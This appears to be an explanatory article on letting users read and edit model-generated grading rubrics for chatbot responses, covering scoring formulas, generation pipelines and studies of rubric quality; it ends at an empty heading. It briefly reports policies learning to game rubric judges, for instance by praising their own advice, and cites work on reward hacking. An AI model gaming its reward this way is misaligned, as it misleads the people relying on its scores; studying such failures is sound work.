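# Generated rubrics as specifications that users can read and edit

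## What a generated rubric is and what it would mean to let people edit it

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a piece of work. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement. A teacher might, for example, mark an essay separately for argument, evidence and grammar instead of giving it one overall grade. Developers of large language models have adopted rubrics because much of what people ask a chatbot for (a summary, medical advice, a letter) has no answer key, so a program can't check whether the response is correct. A rubric breaks the question "is this good?" into smaller questions that a second language model can answer.

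A language model can also write the rubric. Given a request, it produces a list of statements that a good response should satisfy. These are ordinary sentences, so a person can read them and, in principle, correct them. This has led to the proposal that users (the people who make requests) and operators (the developers or firms that configure a system for users) should see the rubric, change what they disagree with, and have the system follow the changed version. Quite a lot has to go right after someone edits the rubric for the response to change as they intended.

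### How a list of criteria becomes a score

A criterion is one statement in a rubric that a response can meet, partly meet or fail. Chen and colleagues require a rubric's criteria to be written in natural language, arranged in an explicit structure and divided into independent units. An evaluator must also be able to check each unit separately and get the same result again. A mark out of ten on its own has none of these properties. Most criteria also carry a weight, a number that sets how much the criterion counts in the total.

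The rubric generator is the model that writes the criteria. "Policy" is machine learning's term for the model that answers the request. The judge, which some researchers call a verifier or an evaluator, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. One model could fill all three roles, but researchers often use separate models. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o to write the rubrics, a smaller OpenAI model to judge, and an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to produce the answers.

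For a request x and a response y, the score is a weighted sum:

score(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ · vⱼ(x, y), with Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and vⱼ(x, y) is the judge's verdict, which is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it fails. Some systems also allow values in between for a criterion that is partly met. Because the weights sum to 1, the score ranges from 0 when no criterion is met to 1 when all are. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a problem with a known answer is a special case of this formula, with a single criterion ("matches the correct answer") whose weight is 1.

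Suppose a tenant asks for an email to a landlord about a broken heater, and the generator writes four criteria. The policy then produces two drafts.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the fault and when it began | 0.4 | met | met |
| Asks for repair by a date | 0.3 | met | failed |
| Is polite | 0.2 | met | met |
| Is under 120 words | 0.1 | failed | met |
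| Score | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Response A is too long but meets every other criterion, so it scores 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. Response B is short and polite but has no request for a date, so it scores 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. A system that keeps the higher-scoring response sends A.

Suppose the tenant deletes the second criterion because she has already agreed a repair date with the landlord by phone. The remaining weights add up to 0.7, so the system divides each by 0.7 to make them sum to 1 again, giving roughly 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. Response A now scores about 0.86 and Response B scores 1.0, which reverses their order, presumably as she wanted. Her deletion also makes the other three criteria count for more, although she didn't edit them.

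Real generators often assign importance in words, which the system then converts to numbers. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that labels each criterion Critical, Major or Minor, with weights of 5, 3 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues use Essential (1.0), Important (0.7) and Optional (0.3), plus a fourth label, Pitfall (0.9), for common errors. Both groups then divide by the total. If the heater criteria were Critical, Major, Minor and Minor, the two drafts would score 0.9 and 0.7 as before. With Essential, Important, Optional and Optional, they would score about 0.87 and 0.70. The differences are small here, but a reader who sees only the word "Important" can't reproduce the score. Tkachenko and colleagues also give each criterion a category, such as Safety or Reasoning, but the category doesn't affect the score, so a user couldn't make the system more careful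 about safety by changing it.

The sign of a weight can also confuse readers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives negative weights to criteria that describe things a response should avoid. A criterion "threatens the landlord" with a weight of −0.2 would lower the score of any draft that met it. Gunjal and colleagues instead phrase their pitfalls as things the response avoids ("the response avoids misinformation"), so that meeting a criterion always raises the score. That is probably the safer convention for a list that untrained people will edit, since anyone who missed a minus sign could penalise what they meant to encourage. The heater rubric has only positive weights.

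Some systems don't use weights. Google Cloud's *evaluation overview*, the documentation of a service for testing language models, describes a score that is the share of criteria a response passes, so every criterion has the same weight. Its example is a request for a four-sentence, optimistic summary of an article on renewable energy. The service generates three criteria: the response is a summary of the article, it has exactly four sentences, and its tone is optimistic. The sample response passes two and scores 66.7%.

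### One rubric per request, or one for all

The heater rubric is a per-prompt rubric, written by the generator for this request only. A static rubric applies unchanged to every request of a given kind. Google Cloud offers both, calling them "adaptive" and "static", and recommends usually starting with adaptive rubrics. It says static rubrics suit developers who want to measure one specific dimension or need the same rubric for every prompt.

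A static rubric for all of the tenant's emails could include "is polite" and "is under 120 words", but not "states the fault and when it began", which makes sense for a repair request and is useless for a birthday invitation. Static rubrics therefore tend to be generic. The fixed rubric that Gunjal and colleagues built for comparison, for example, contained items like "response is concise" and "response contains correct information". The advantage of a static rubric is that a person can learn it once and know it will be the same tomorrow.

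*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) puts the two on one scale. At one end is what AI developers call a constitution, a fixed set of written principles that applies to every request. Shan and Shao write it as P(R), a probability distribution over possible criteria before anyone has seen a request. At the other end is a per-prompt rubric, which comes from P(R | x), the distribution given the request x. A rubric for a whole field, such as medicine, falls in between. They present this as a shared notation and don't claim that real systems calculate these probabilities exactly. It is still useful for thinking about editing, because if a rubric is one draw from a distribution, the tenant who corrects it has corrected only that draw. Asking the generator for a new rubric for the same email (regeneration) may produce a different list.

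### Where the rubric sits, and who can see it

Rubrics are used in evaluation, in training, and when a system answers someone. Scores can be calculated the same way in all three cases, but the cases differ a great deal in who gets to read the rubric and what editing it could accomplish.

In evaluation, a developer scores a model's responses to compare models or find faults. The developer can usually see the whole process, but the people who will eventually use the model normally see none of it. Google Cloud gives developers a pass or fail verdict and a reason for each criterion. In the renewable-energy example, the judge fails the summary on the optimism criterion because its last sentence mentions trouble with the grid. Developers can also review and customise the generated criteria before scoring. Editing the rubric here changes the measurement, but the model stays the same until a developer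 acts on the new scores.

In training, the score becomes a reward for reinforcement learning. The policy produces several responses to a prompt, the judge scores them against the rubric, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training repeats this over thousands of prompts. By the time the tenant asks for her email, any influence the rubrics had is spread through the model's parameters, and she has no rubric to read or edit. An edit to a training rubric would need a training run to take effect, and would then affect everyone who uses the model.

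Developers and the specialists they pay see the rubrics used only in training, but users normally don't. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a CNN report, describes experts who work through Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. They consult others in their field, write a rubric and grade a model's responses with it. People write these rubrics, but generated ones could be used in the same way. Developers guard this kind of material closely. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a cyberattack that may have exposed several AI companies' labelling protocols and training strategies. The article doesn't mention rubrics, but developers plausibly want to keep written grading instructions from competitors too. Some rubrics are published. Gunjal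 and colleagues, for example, released those they generated for about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of scientific ones, but the audience for such a release is other researchers.

At the time of use, the rubric affects the response that someone is waiting for. In best-of-N, the policy generates N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score, as with the two heater emails. The rubric can also guide revision. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents a feature that does this for AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps). The developer supplies a rubric along with the task. A separate grader checks the work against each criterion and explains what passed and what failed, and the agent tries again. By default this loop runs at most three times, and the developer can raise the limit to twenty. The rubric has no weights; the work either satisfies it or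 needs another revision. If the rubric doesn't fit the work, for example because it contradicts the task description, the evaluation ends in failure. Users could cause this by editing the rubric or the task description without updating the other.

Here an edit could matter within minutes to the person who makes it. In Anthropic's documentation, though, that person is a developer writing code. The tenant would see the rubric only if the operator of the product she uses chose to display it.

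### What showing the rubric would have to achieve

People make two claims for rubrics, often together. Shan and Shao separate them, listing interpretability (a reader can understand why a response scored high or low) and controllability (someone can decide which aspects of quality the system rewards) as distinct reasons for training with rubrics. For a rubric that users can read and edit, the corresponding terms are transparency and steerability. Transparency is how well a reader of the rubric can tell why a response got its score. Steerability is how reliably an edit changes scores or behaviour in the intended way without changing anything else.

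A system can offer transparency without control, or control without transparency. A read-only rubric would be transparent if the score were really the sum of its items, but users couldn't change how drafts are judged. A slider marked "shorter" might work every time and still leave users with no idea why one draft scored higher than another.

Showing how a score was calculated helps users judge an email only if the rubric has the right criteria. The heater rubric doesn't check whether the email gives the tenant's address or phone number. A draft could score a perfect 1.0, with every point explained in the table, and the landlord might still not know which flat to visit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes the rubric score in training as a "proxy objective", a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. The score on a user's screen is likewise a stand-in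 for the quality of the email.

The score also has to follow from the criteria, and in some designs a reader can't check that it does. Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of combining criteria. In explicit aggregation, the judge rules on each criterion and the system computes the weighted sum. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. A user who saw the rubric in the implicit case would see the judge's instructions but couldn't work out how much the missing date had lowered Response B's score. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that explicit weights are easier to interpret, though hard to tune.

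A reader who can see how a score is added up may still dispute the verdicts behind it. For example, they may doubt that a summary is less optimistic because it mentions that the grid needs work. Google Cloud prints a reason that the developer can dispute. Anthropic's grader also explains its result, but the documentation calls its internal reasoning "opaque", and while the grader runs, the developer can see only that it is working.

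Steerability requires edits to take effect. If the tenant changes "under 120 words" to "under 80 words", the judge now has to fail a 100-word draft. If she also expects a shorter email, the policy has to write one that still includes the date the heater broke. A change in the score doesn't guarantee a change in the writing, because a system can re-score the same drafts without producing a better one. The wording of the edit matters too. The judge in Tkachenko and colleagues' system is given only the response and a single criterion, never the original request, so each criterion must make sense alone. For such a judge, "asks for repair by 14 November" works better than "mentions the deadline I gave", which omits the date to check for.

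The effect of an edit also has to last. The tenant who wants short emails probably still wants them next week, when she writes to her insurer and the generator produces a new rubric without reference to the old one. Anthropic lets developers upload a rubric as a file and reuse it in later sessions, which works for a list that somebody has written and means to keep. But a per-prompt rubric applies to only one request, so the system would have to store her preference separately and apply it to the rubrics it generates later.

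## Where the criteria come from

The tenant can judge whether "asks for repair by a date" belongs in her rubric because she knows what she wants from her landlord. "Stays in English throughout" would be harder for her to judge, since it looks absurd unless she knows that a model kept switching languages. A reader's ability to check or correct criteria depends on what the rubric generator was given. It may receive only the request, or also an expert's answer, a pair of responses to compare, or responses from a policy that is still in training. For the heater email, these inputs might lead to criteria like the following.

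| What the generator receives | A criterion it might write | What someone needs to know to edit it |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | Asks for repair by a date | What the email is for |
| The request and an expert's answer | Mentions the landlord's legal duty to repair heating | Whether this is essential or just how the expert did it |
| Two responses | Has no bullet points | What the responses looked like, and whose preference the criterion reflects |
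| Responses from a policy in training | Stays in English throughout | What the policy was getting wrong at the time |

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics differently, by who writes the criteria and whether the list changes during training. Criteria can also be drawn from other inputs, such as a conversation with the person who commissioned the work, comparisons a user has already made, or a user's past requests.

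### The request alone

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, used this procedure as a baseline. They gave o3-mini a request and a page of instructions on writing rubrics. According to the instructions, the criteria should cover everything the request asks for without overlapping, and each should test one idea with a yes-or-no answer. For example, the instructions replace "Response is too verbose" with "Response is less than 500 words long". The model outputs a list of criteria with weights from 1 to 10.

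The second version is much easier for a judge to apply, but it contains a number, and a reader can't tell whether the user asked for that limit or the generator guessed it. Still, this is probably the easiest kind of rubric for an ordinary user to correct, since she only needs to know her own purpose. Most of the faults will come from things she didn't say. For example, no generator could work out from the tenant's request that she had already agreed a repair date by phone.

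One step in Rubricon, the pipeline that Tkachenko and colleagues built, could help with the guessing. A model splits the request into separate requirements and attaches a word-for-word quote from the request to each one. It then checks whether the rubric covers each requirement and writes new criteria for any gaps. The finished rubric has no field for these quotes, but an interface could show them beside the criteria so that the tenant could see which criteria came from her own words.

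Rubrics written from the request alone seem weaker than rubrics that draw on more than the request. Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on each kind and tested it on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares its answers with a reference model's. Qwen won 39.5% of comparisons after training on o3-mini's rubrics and 46.4% after training on human-written ones. The human-written rubrics did better on seven of the study's nine measures.

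Tkachenko and colleagues ran an existing rubric generator, QSRG, first with the request alone, then with sample responses and any expert material that came with the task. They checked whether its rubrics ranked eight models' responses in the same order as rubrics written by experts, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics by physicians, the extra material raised the correlation from 0.172 to 0.279. It also helped on two other benchmarks. On a fourth, the correlation fell from 0.361 to 0.267, although that benchmark had only 28 tasks and the estimates are noisy.

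### The request and an expert's answer

Rubricon can also give the generator an expert's reference answer or step-by-step reasoning. The generator writes each criterion along with a rationale, a category and an importance label. One sample criterion in the instructions concerns GLP-1 drugs, which are used for diabetes and weight loss. It requires the response to state that the US regulator had not approved them for migraine as of October 2024. Its rationale is that the request asks about approval, and its importance label is Critical.

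This criterion contains the answer to the question. The person who asked presumably doesn't know the answer, so she can't tell if the criterion is wrong, and the date means it could become wrong later. To edit it sensibly, she would need a source or an expert. The rationale field is meant to help, and the generator's instructions are to cite the material it was given where it can.

Like editing the category, however, editing the rationale doesn't affect the score, because Rubricon's judge doesn't receive the rationale. If an interface let users edit all four fields, only their changes to the wording and the importance would affect the score.

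A reference answer also brings the expert's personal choices into the criteria. Suppose a housing adviser's model email offers the landlord two times for a visit. A generator might turn this into the criterion "offers two times for a visit", which would penalise a good email from a tenant who is free only on Tuesday. To prevent this, Rubricon's instructions describe the reference as one example of a good answer and say that other good answers should pass too. Tkachenko and colleagues also tried having a model compare responses with the expert's answer and turn the shortcomings into new criteria, but these tended to treat the expert's particular details as requirements. Expert answers are also not always of a high standard. The human-written answers in HealthBench didn't score highly under HealthBench's own expert rubrics, so Rubricon's instructions say that these answers may not be correct.

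The expert's answer is optional in Rubricon, but the generator always receives sample responses from a strong model. It writes five draft rubrics, and the pipeline then calculates an "edge" for each criterion c:

edge(c) = (share of strong-model responses that pass c) − (share of weak-model responses that pass c)

Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average edge. It then adds criteria for whatever the draft missed, partly by having a model write a deliberately poor response that still passes and identifying its flaws. Finally, it removes criteria that an evasive answer could satisfy or that weak responses pass clearly more often than strong ones. After two rounds of adding and removing criteria, the rubrics' rankings had an average correlation of 0.428 with expert rankings across four benchmarks, compared with 0.364 for the selected first draft and 0.393 for the best competing method.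 At a correlation of 0.428, the rubrics' rankings still often disagree with the experts'.

The generated lists are also long. For everyday consumer tasks such as shopping and cooking, experts wrote an average of 7.4 criteria per task, while Rubricon produced 25. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that human experts always review the generated criteria. That seems right for the GLP-1 criterion, though a reviewing physician still wouldn't know what a particular patient wanted from the answer.

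### Two responses, one of them preferred

Rubricon assumes that the stronger model usually gives the better response. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, instead start from public datasets that pair two responses to a request and record which one is better. Their procedure has three steps:

1. A large model diagnoses each response separately, looking at things like accuracy and completeness. For every fault it must quote the passage in the response and point to the part of the request that it concerns.
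2. The model receives both diagnoses and writes a short rubric. This consists mainly of "hard rules", things a response must do or must avoid, and each rule has to distinguish between the two responses.
3. A judge compares the two responses again using the rubric. If it picks the response that the dataset records as worse, the rubric is thrown away.

Liu and colleagues ran this on a sample of 3,000 requests and trained a smaller generator on the rubrics that were kept. The third step checks only the training data. When the trained generator is in use, it receives a request and two new responses with no recorded preference between them, so its rubric can't be tested against one. The generator also needs both responses before it can write a rubric, so a user couldn't edit the rubric in advance to steer the first draft.

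One of their examples is a request for an executive summary of a digital marketing company's website. The worse response has headings and numbered lists and breaks off mid-sentence. The generator wrote two hard rules, one against stopping mid-sentence and one against headings and bullet points that nobody requested. The first rule is uncontroversial, but the second is a matter of taste, and plenty of people who ask for an executive summary would welcome bullet points. A user who saw only the second rule might assume it was a convention of executive summaries. To decide whether to delete it, she would need to see both responses and know that the rule describes a difference between them.

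With these rubrics, the best version of CDRRM picked the better response 88.3% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks. RM-R1, the strongest earlier rubric-based system with results on all three, scored 83.5%. The difference is 4.8 percentage points, which Liu and colleagues report as a 5.7% (relative) improvement. In a test of the comparison step with a smaller model, the judge scored 76.4% without a rubric, 79.0% with rubrics written in one step and 85.8% with rubrics based on the two diagnoses. Most of the benefit therefore came from the comparison step rather than from simply having a list of criteria.

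### Responses from a policy in training

The procedures described so far produce a fixed list. Rezaei and colleagues' Online Rubrics Elicitation changes the list while the policy learns. It starts with a human-written rubric for each request. At every training step, the current policy and a comparison model each answer the request eight times. The comparison model is either the policy as it was before training or a slightly older version of the current policy. Another model, the extractor, compares each pair of responses and turns differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover into new criteria with weights. A further call merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria. The judge scores the responses on the old and new criteria together, and the policy learns from that score.

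People who write rubrics in advance can't foresee every bad behavior a policy will learn. One known example is self-praise, where a response calls its own advice the most relevant and the judge accepts the claim.

In one published example, the request is for an economical way to make a compound from glyoxal, and any hazards involved. The human-written rubric has 20 criteria, and the extractor added 13. One added criterion requires the response to stay in the same language, which makes sense only to someone who knows that policies sometimes switch languages during training. Another covers scaling up production, which the request doesn't mention. The positive weights add up to 51 in the human-written rubric and 43 in the added criteria, so nearly half of the available points come from the added criteria.

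Some added criteria conflict with the original rubric. The human-written rubric requires the response to include glyoxal as the starting material. Under an added criterion, the plan should use glyoxal unless there is a strongly justified advantage in using something else. A response that made a strong case for starting from another chemical would fail the original criterion but could pass the added one.

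Someone who wanted to edit this rubric would need to know which responses led to each added criterion, and whether the policy still behaves that way. The algorithm discards the added criteria and starts again at each step, so only edits to the human-written part would persist. Even deleting a human-written criterion might not work, because the extractor looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and could write the same criterion again.

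Training this way raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 46.4% with the human-written rubrics alone to 55.0%. Much of that gain probably reflects longer answers, which judges tend to favour. On the version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, and the model had scored 28.2% before any training. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, was also smaller, from 36.2% to 38.1%.

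Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. They assume that there is a complete set of true criteria, of which the written rubric contains only some, and show that

‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ S · Σ|w_missing|

Here g_true is the training update that the complete set would produce, g_rubric is the update from the written rubric, and S depends on the policy. The sum is the total weight of the missing criteria, so the fewer that are missing, the smaller the possible error. But this only supports adding criteria that belong to the true set. If the extractor adds one that doesn't, such as scaling up production for a user who wants a single small batch, g_rubric can move further from g_true.

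EvoRubric (Guan et al.) goes further by having the policy write the new criteria itself. A frozen copy of the original model screens them for errors and unsupported requirements. The system stores up to ten criteria for each request, drops a criterion once every response satisfies it, and discards the oldest when the store is full. With an 8-billion-parameter model, EvoRubric averaged 56.3 over five benchmarks, compared with 52.9 for a fixed rubric. It also keeps a separate base rubric that never changes, which would be the natural place for criteria a user had approved.

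### Criteria that separate responses and criteria that people want

Apart from the first, these procedures all favour criteria that tell responses apart. Under the weighted sum, the difference between two scores is

score(A) − score(B) = Σⱼ wⱼ · (vⱼ(A) − vⱼ(B))

If both responses meet a criterion, its term is zero and it can't affect which one wins. Both of the tenant's drafts were polite and stated the fault and when it began. A generator that kept only the criteria separating the drafts would keep the repair date and the word limit but drop the main point of the email. A tenant reading that list might reasonably wonder whether the system had understood her.

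Liu and colleagues give an example where the criteria a user would recognise don't identify the better response. The question is whether JavaScript is a front-end or a back-end language (whether it runs in the browser or on the server). One response is a complete short paragraph, and the other is longer, with headings, but stops mid-sentence. A rubric written in one step requires the response to identify JavaScript as mainly front-end and to mention Node.js, the software that runs it on servers. Anyone asking the question would want those things, but both responses include them, and the judge chose the unfinished one for its structure and detail. CDRRM's rubric instead requires that the response isn't cut off and that it has a clear conclusion, and the judge chose correctly. The user would surely agree that the response shouldn't be cut off, though she would never have thought to write that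 down. Requiring a clear conclusion is odd for an answer that needs only three sentences.

Rubricon can remove criteria that a user would want to keep. In one of its examples, someone writes that a friend has eaten peanuts, has a swollen throat and is struggling to breathe, and asks whether over-the-counter medicine is enough. The first draft of the rubric included a criterion that the response shouldn't reassure the user that the friend can safely be treated at home. Rubricon later deleted this criterion as "shallow". It is instructed to treat most prohibitions that way, because a response can pass them by saying nothing on the subject. After this and other deletions, the correlation between the rubric's ranking of eight responses and the physicians' ranking rose from 0.420 to 0.925.

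A criterion can also have the opposite problem and separate responses for a bad reason. Guan and colleagues warn that a discriminating criterion "may encode an unsupported requirement", and the ban on bullet points could be one. Benchmark accuracy may not reveal this, since a rule can pick the better response every time while describing something the user doesn't care about. Testing whether people find generated criteria valid requires asking them.

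Comparing responses can also bring out something the user did ask for. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a programmer requests a function called "int_to_mini_romank", and one response leaves off the final "k". The one-step rubric omits the name, while CDRRM's requires it exactly. This criterion separates the responses, and the programmer could also check it against her own request. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often a criterion does both.

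## What people learn from seeing the criteria

Suppose the tenant's email scores 0.9 and the screen shows her the four criteria behind that number. She now knows what the system checked, but the criteria could still be wrong, and she might not notice. Most of the evidence on both points comes from models using rubrics, and much less comes from people reading them.

### Whether the list has the right criteria

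*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written and model-written rubrics on 1,147 pairs of responses. The pairs came from existing datasets and were chosen because they were hard to judge, such as those where the worse response is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one or has neater formatting. Two annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer combined their lists. A judge then picked the better response using either the human-written rubric or one that a model had written from the request.

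Judges were far more accurate with the human-written rubrics than with the model-written ones, which gave an accuracy of about 58%. Zhang and colleagues report the gap as 27%, which almost certainly means percentage points. A relative gain of 27% would raise accuracy only to about 74%, whereas *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that the human-written rubrics raised another judge's accuracy on the same benchmark by 24.1 points, from 59.0% to about 83%. Zhang and colleagues also found that more computation at the time of judging didn't close the gap, so the weakness seems to lie in the model-written criteria.

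Their explanation is that models write criteria for what a request states but often miss what it implies. A walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes, even if the request mentions neither. Gaps like this are a good reason to show people the rubric. Someone planning a tour for her grandmother knows her grandmother will need to sit down, so she might well notice that the rubric doesn't mention rest breaks.

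Because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, the gap is probably smaller for ordinary requests. Better generation can also nearly close the gap. The method in *Support Vector Rubrics* learns which criteria separate hard pairs of responses, and its rubrics came within 0.3 points of the human-written ones. The generated rubrics did slightly better on chat but worse on safety, where the human-written rubrics better captured when a model should refuse.

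Human-written rubrics are not always better than model-written ones. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared three kinds of rubric for questions that need long, researched answers. Human-written rubrics won 28% of their match-ups, model-written rubrics won 40%, and the study's own method won 70%.

### When a rubric is worse than none

A judge can be less accurate with a poor rubric than with none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, using two sets of response pairs. They used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. The other set, PPE, has about 10,200 pairs and records which response people preferred. The same model wrote the rubrics and judged the responses.

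| Rubric | GPT-4o on JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 on JudgeBench | GPT-4o on PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9% | 41.5% | 55.2% |
| Written from the request and sample responses | 66.8% | 56.0% | 64.7% |
| The same, after refinement | 73.3% | 64.8% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o scored below chance on JudgeBench when it used rubrics written from the request alone. Shen and colleagues blame generic criteria, which add noise or distract the judge. Ties may also contribute, since two responses that fully satisfy a rubric get the same score. A user shown the criteria beside each choice might still have taken them as a reason to trust it.

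The drop isn't inevitable. In a later test in *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the newer model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote rubrics from the request alone, and a judge using them scored 67.3% on JudgeBench. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but simple rubrics from newer models seem to do better.

Overlapping criteria are another problem that Shen and colleagues identify. If the tenant's rubric included "is polite", "has a courteous tone" and "avoids hostile language", one rude sentence could cost her three times. They give a formula for why this matters. Each criterion has some tendency to favour the better response, μ, and some error. For a whole rubric with weights w, the upper limit on the chance of picking the wrong response falls as this ratio rises:

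Ξ = (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

The numerator is the criteria's combined tendency to favour the better response. In the denominator, Σ records the size of their errors and how strongly those errors are correlated. Suppose there are m equally informative, noisy and weighted criteria, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The ratio is then m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) times its value for a single criterion. For 25 criteria with ρ = 0.5, that is 25/13, or about 1.9. On these assumptions, 25 overlapping criteria give about the same ratio as two independent ones, although a reader would probably think the list was a very thorough check.

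Shen and colleagues' refinement removes overlapping criteria, but it also makes the list longer. If more than two of eight sample responses meet a criterion, the method splits it into narrower ones. It also drops criteria that favour a weaker model's responses over a stronger model's. On JudgeBench, the refinement increased the average rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20. The judge became more accurate, but a person would have nearly three times as many criteria to read.

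The weights in the most accurate version are also harder to interpret. They depend on how much the criteria overlap, so an important criterion may get a low weight because it duplicates others. When a model assigned the weights by importance instead, GPT-4o scored 72.4% on JudgeBench, compared with 73.3% with the most accurate version's weights. An operator who wants weights that users can understand would lose only about one percentage point.

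Long lists of criteria are common. Tkachenko and colleagues report that their generated rubrics averaged 23.4 criteria on HealthBench, compared with 14.7 for the experts' rubrics. On PRBench, a set of professional questions, the averages were 38.8 and 16.6. The people who wrote rubrics for Zhang and colleagues mostly needed only four to six criteria. Extra criteria don't always improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues refined rubrics over as many as fifteen rounds and found that the lists kept growing after accuracy had largely levelled off.

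### Why a bad criterion can look reasonable

A criterion can sound sensible but require something that a good answer doesn't need. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime. The rubric already requires the answer 29. A model then proposes a second criterion, that the response should check the options in "at least two separate reasoning steps" before answering.

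One way to test this new criterion about the number of steps is to take a response that meets it and edit the response until it doesn't. The original response finds factors of 21, 27 and 33 and explains why 29 is prime, while the edited version gives only the letter of the answer. A model comparing the two prefers the original. That preference doesn't show that the criterion is useful, because the original is better for justifying its answer, not because of its number of steps.

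Yang and colleagues therefore add a second test, in which a model writes the best response it can without meeting the criterion. The resulting response fully justifies the answer in one step, by noting that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting this into two steps doesn't improve it, so the comparison ends in a tie and the system rejects the criterion. The system accepts a criterion only if it improves the response in both tests.

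The extra reasoning step would be only a nuisance in most answers, but unnecessary criteria can also reward wrong answers. In another of their examples, the correct answer to a question is "Canberra", and the rubric has one criterion for correctness and two for style, all with equal weight. A wrong answer that meets both style criteria scores two thirds, while the correct answer scores one third if it meets neither.

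Yang and colleagues then tested whether reading a rubric is enough to spot a bad criterion. They took 200 rubrics from each of three benchmarks and had a model add one plausible but harmful criterion to a copy of each. Two other models had to identify the better version, either by reading the rubrics or by comparing example responses written to fit them. The table gives the share they got right, with half credit for ties.

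| Benchmark | DeepSeek, reading rubrics | DeepSeek, comparing responses | Gemini, reading rubrics | Gemini, comparing responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 72% | 84% | 36% | 77% |
| HealthBench | 40% | 91% | 15% | 76% |
| ResearchQA | 38% | 73% | 34% | 65% |

In five of the six tests that used only the rubrics, the models did worse than chance, usually favouring the version with the harmful criterion. They may have mistaken the longer list for the more thorough one. A physician reading a health rubric might do much better than 15%. Yang and colleagues think human experts would struggle too, but this experiment didn't include any.

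The results still suggest that showing examples beside each criterion would be a useful interface feature. Suppose a generator copied the criterion "offers two times for a visit" from a housing adviser's email. The tenant might accept it as standard advice. If she also saw a good email that offered only Tuesday, she would have a better reason to delete the criterion.

### What experts, lay users and models put on the list

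In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts, lay users and models to write criteria for the same requests. The experts were five dietitians and five maths teachers. The ten lay users had previously had help from a dietitian or nutritionist, or from a tutor or teaching assistant. The five models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each person wrote criteria for three requests in their field, and the models covered both fields. They all wrote criteria first from the request alone and then again after reading three sample answers.

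The table shows typical criteria for one of the nutrition requests, about a breakfast cereal, and what each group tended to miss across the nutrition requests.

| Group | A criterion they wrote | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | Recommends cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein | Formatting, until they had read the sample answers |
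| Lay users | Lists every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Whether a diet is safe |
| Models | Assesses the cereal's added sugars and their potential effect | Asking the client follow-up questions |

The dietitians' criteria included specific limits that weren't in the request. They also wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about follow-up questions before seeing any answers, while the models wrote none in either round. Lay users cared more about presentation, such as bullet points and plain language. The models' criteria mostly restated the request. For a question from a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease, for example, one model's criterion was that the advice should be clear, actionable and suitable for a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease. That criterion is easy to read, but it wouldn't help her tell good advice from bad.

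After reading the sample answers, people added criteria for things that were missing or wrong. For example, when one answer recommended a paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian added a criterion against both. The models instead tended to turn what was already in the answers into criteria. Szymanski and colleagues warn that this could make errors look legitimate, because a mistake in a sample answer could become a requirement for later answers.

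Some of the models' criteria contradicted what professionals wanted. One required an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, a measure of how quickly food raises blood sugar, but a dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term. In maths, a model's criterion required a breakdown of the next steps, but a teacher wanted the hint to stop after the first step so that the student could try it. Someone who saw only the model's criterion could not tell from it that a professional might want the opposite.

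The study had only five experts and five lay users in each field. The models date from 2024 or earlier and received minimal instructions, so current models with better prompts would probably write more specific criteria. Participants worked separately, so the study didn't test whether a client would understand a dietitian's list.

### Checking a verdict piece by piece

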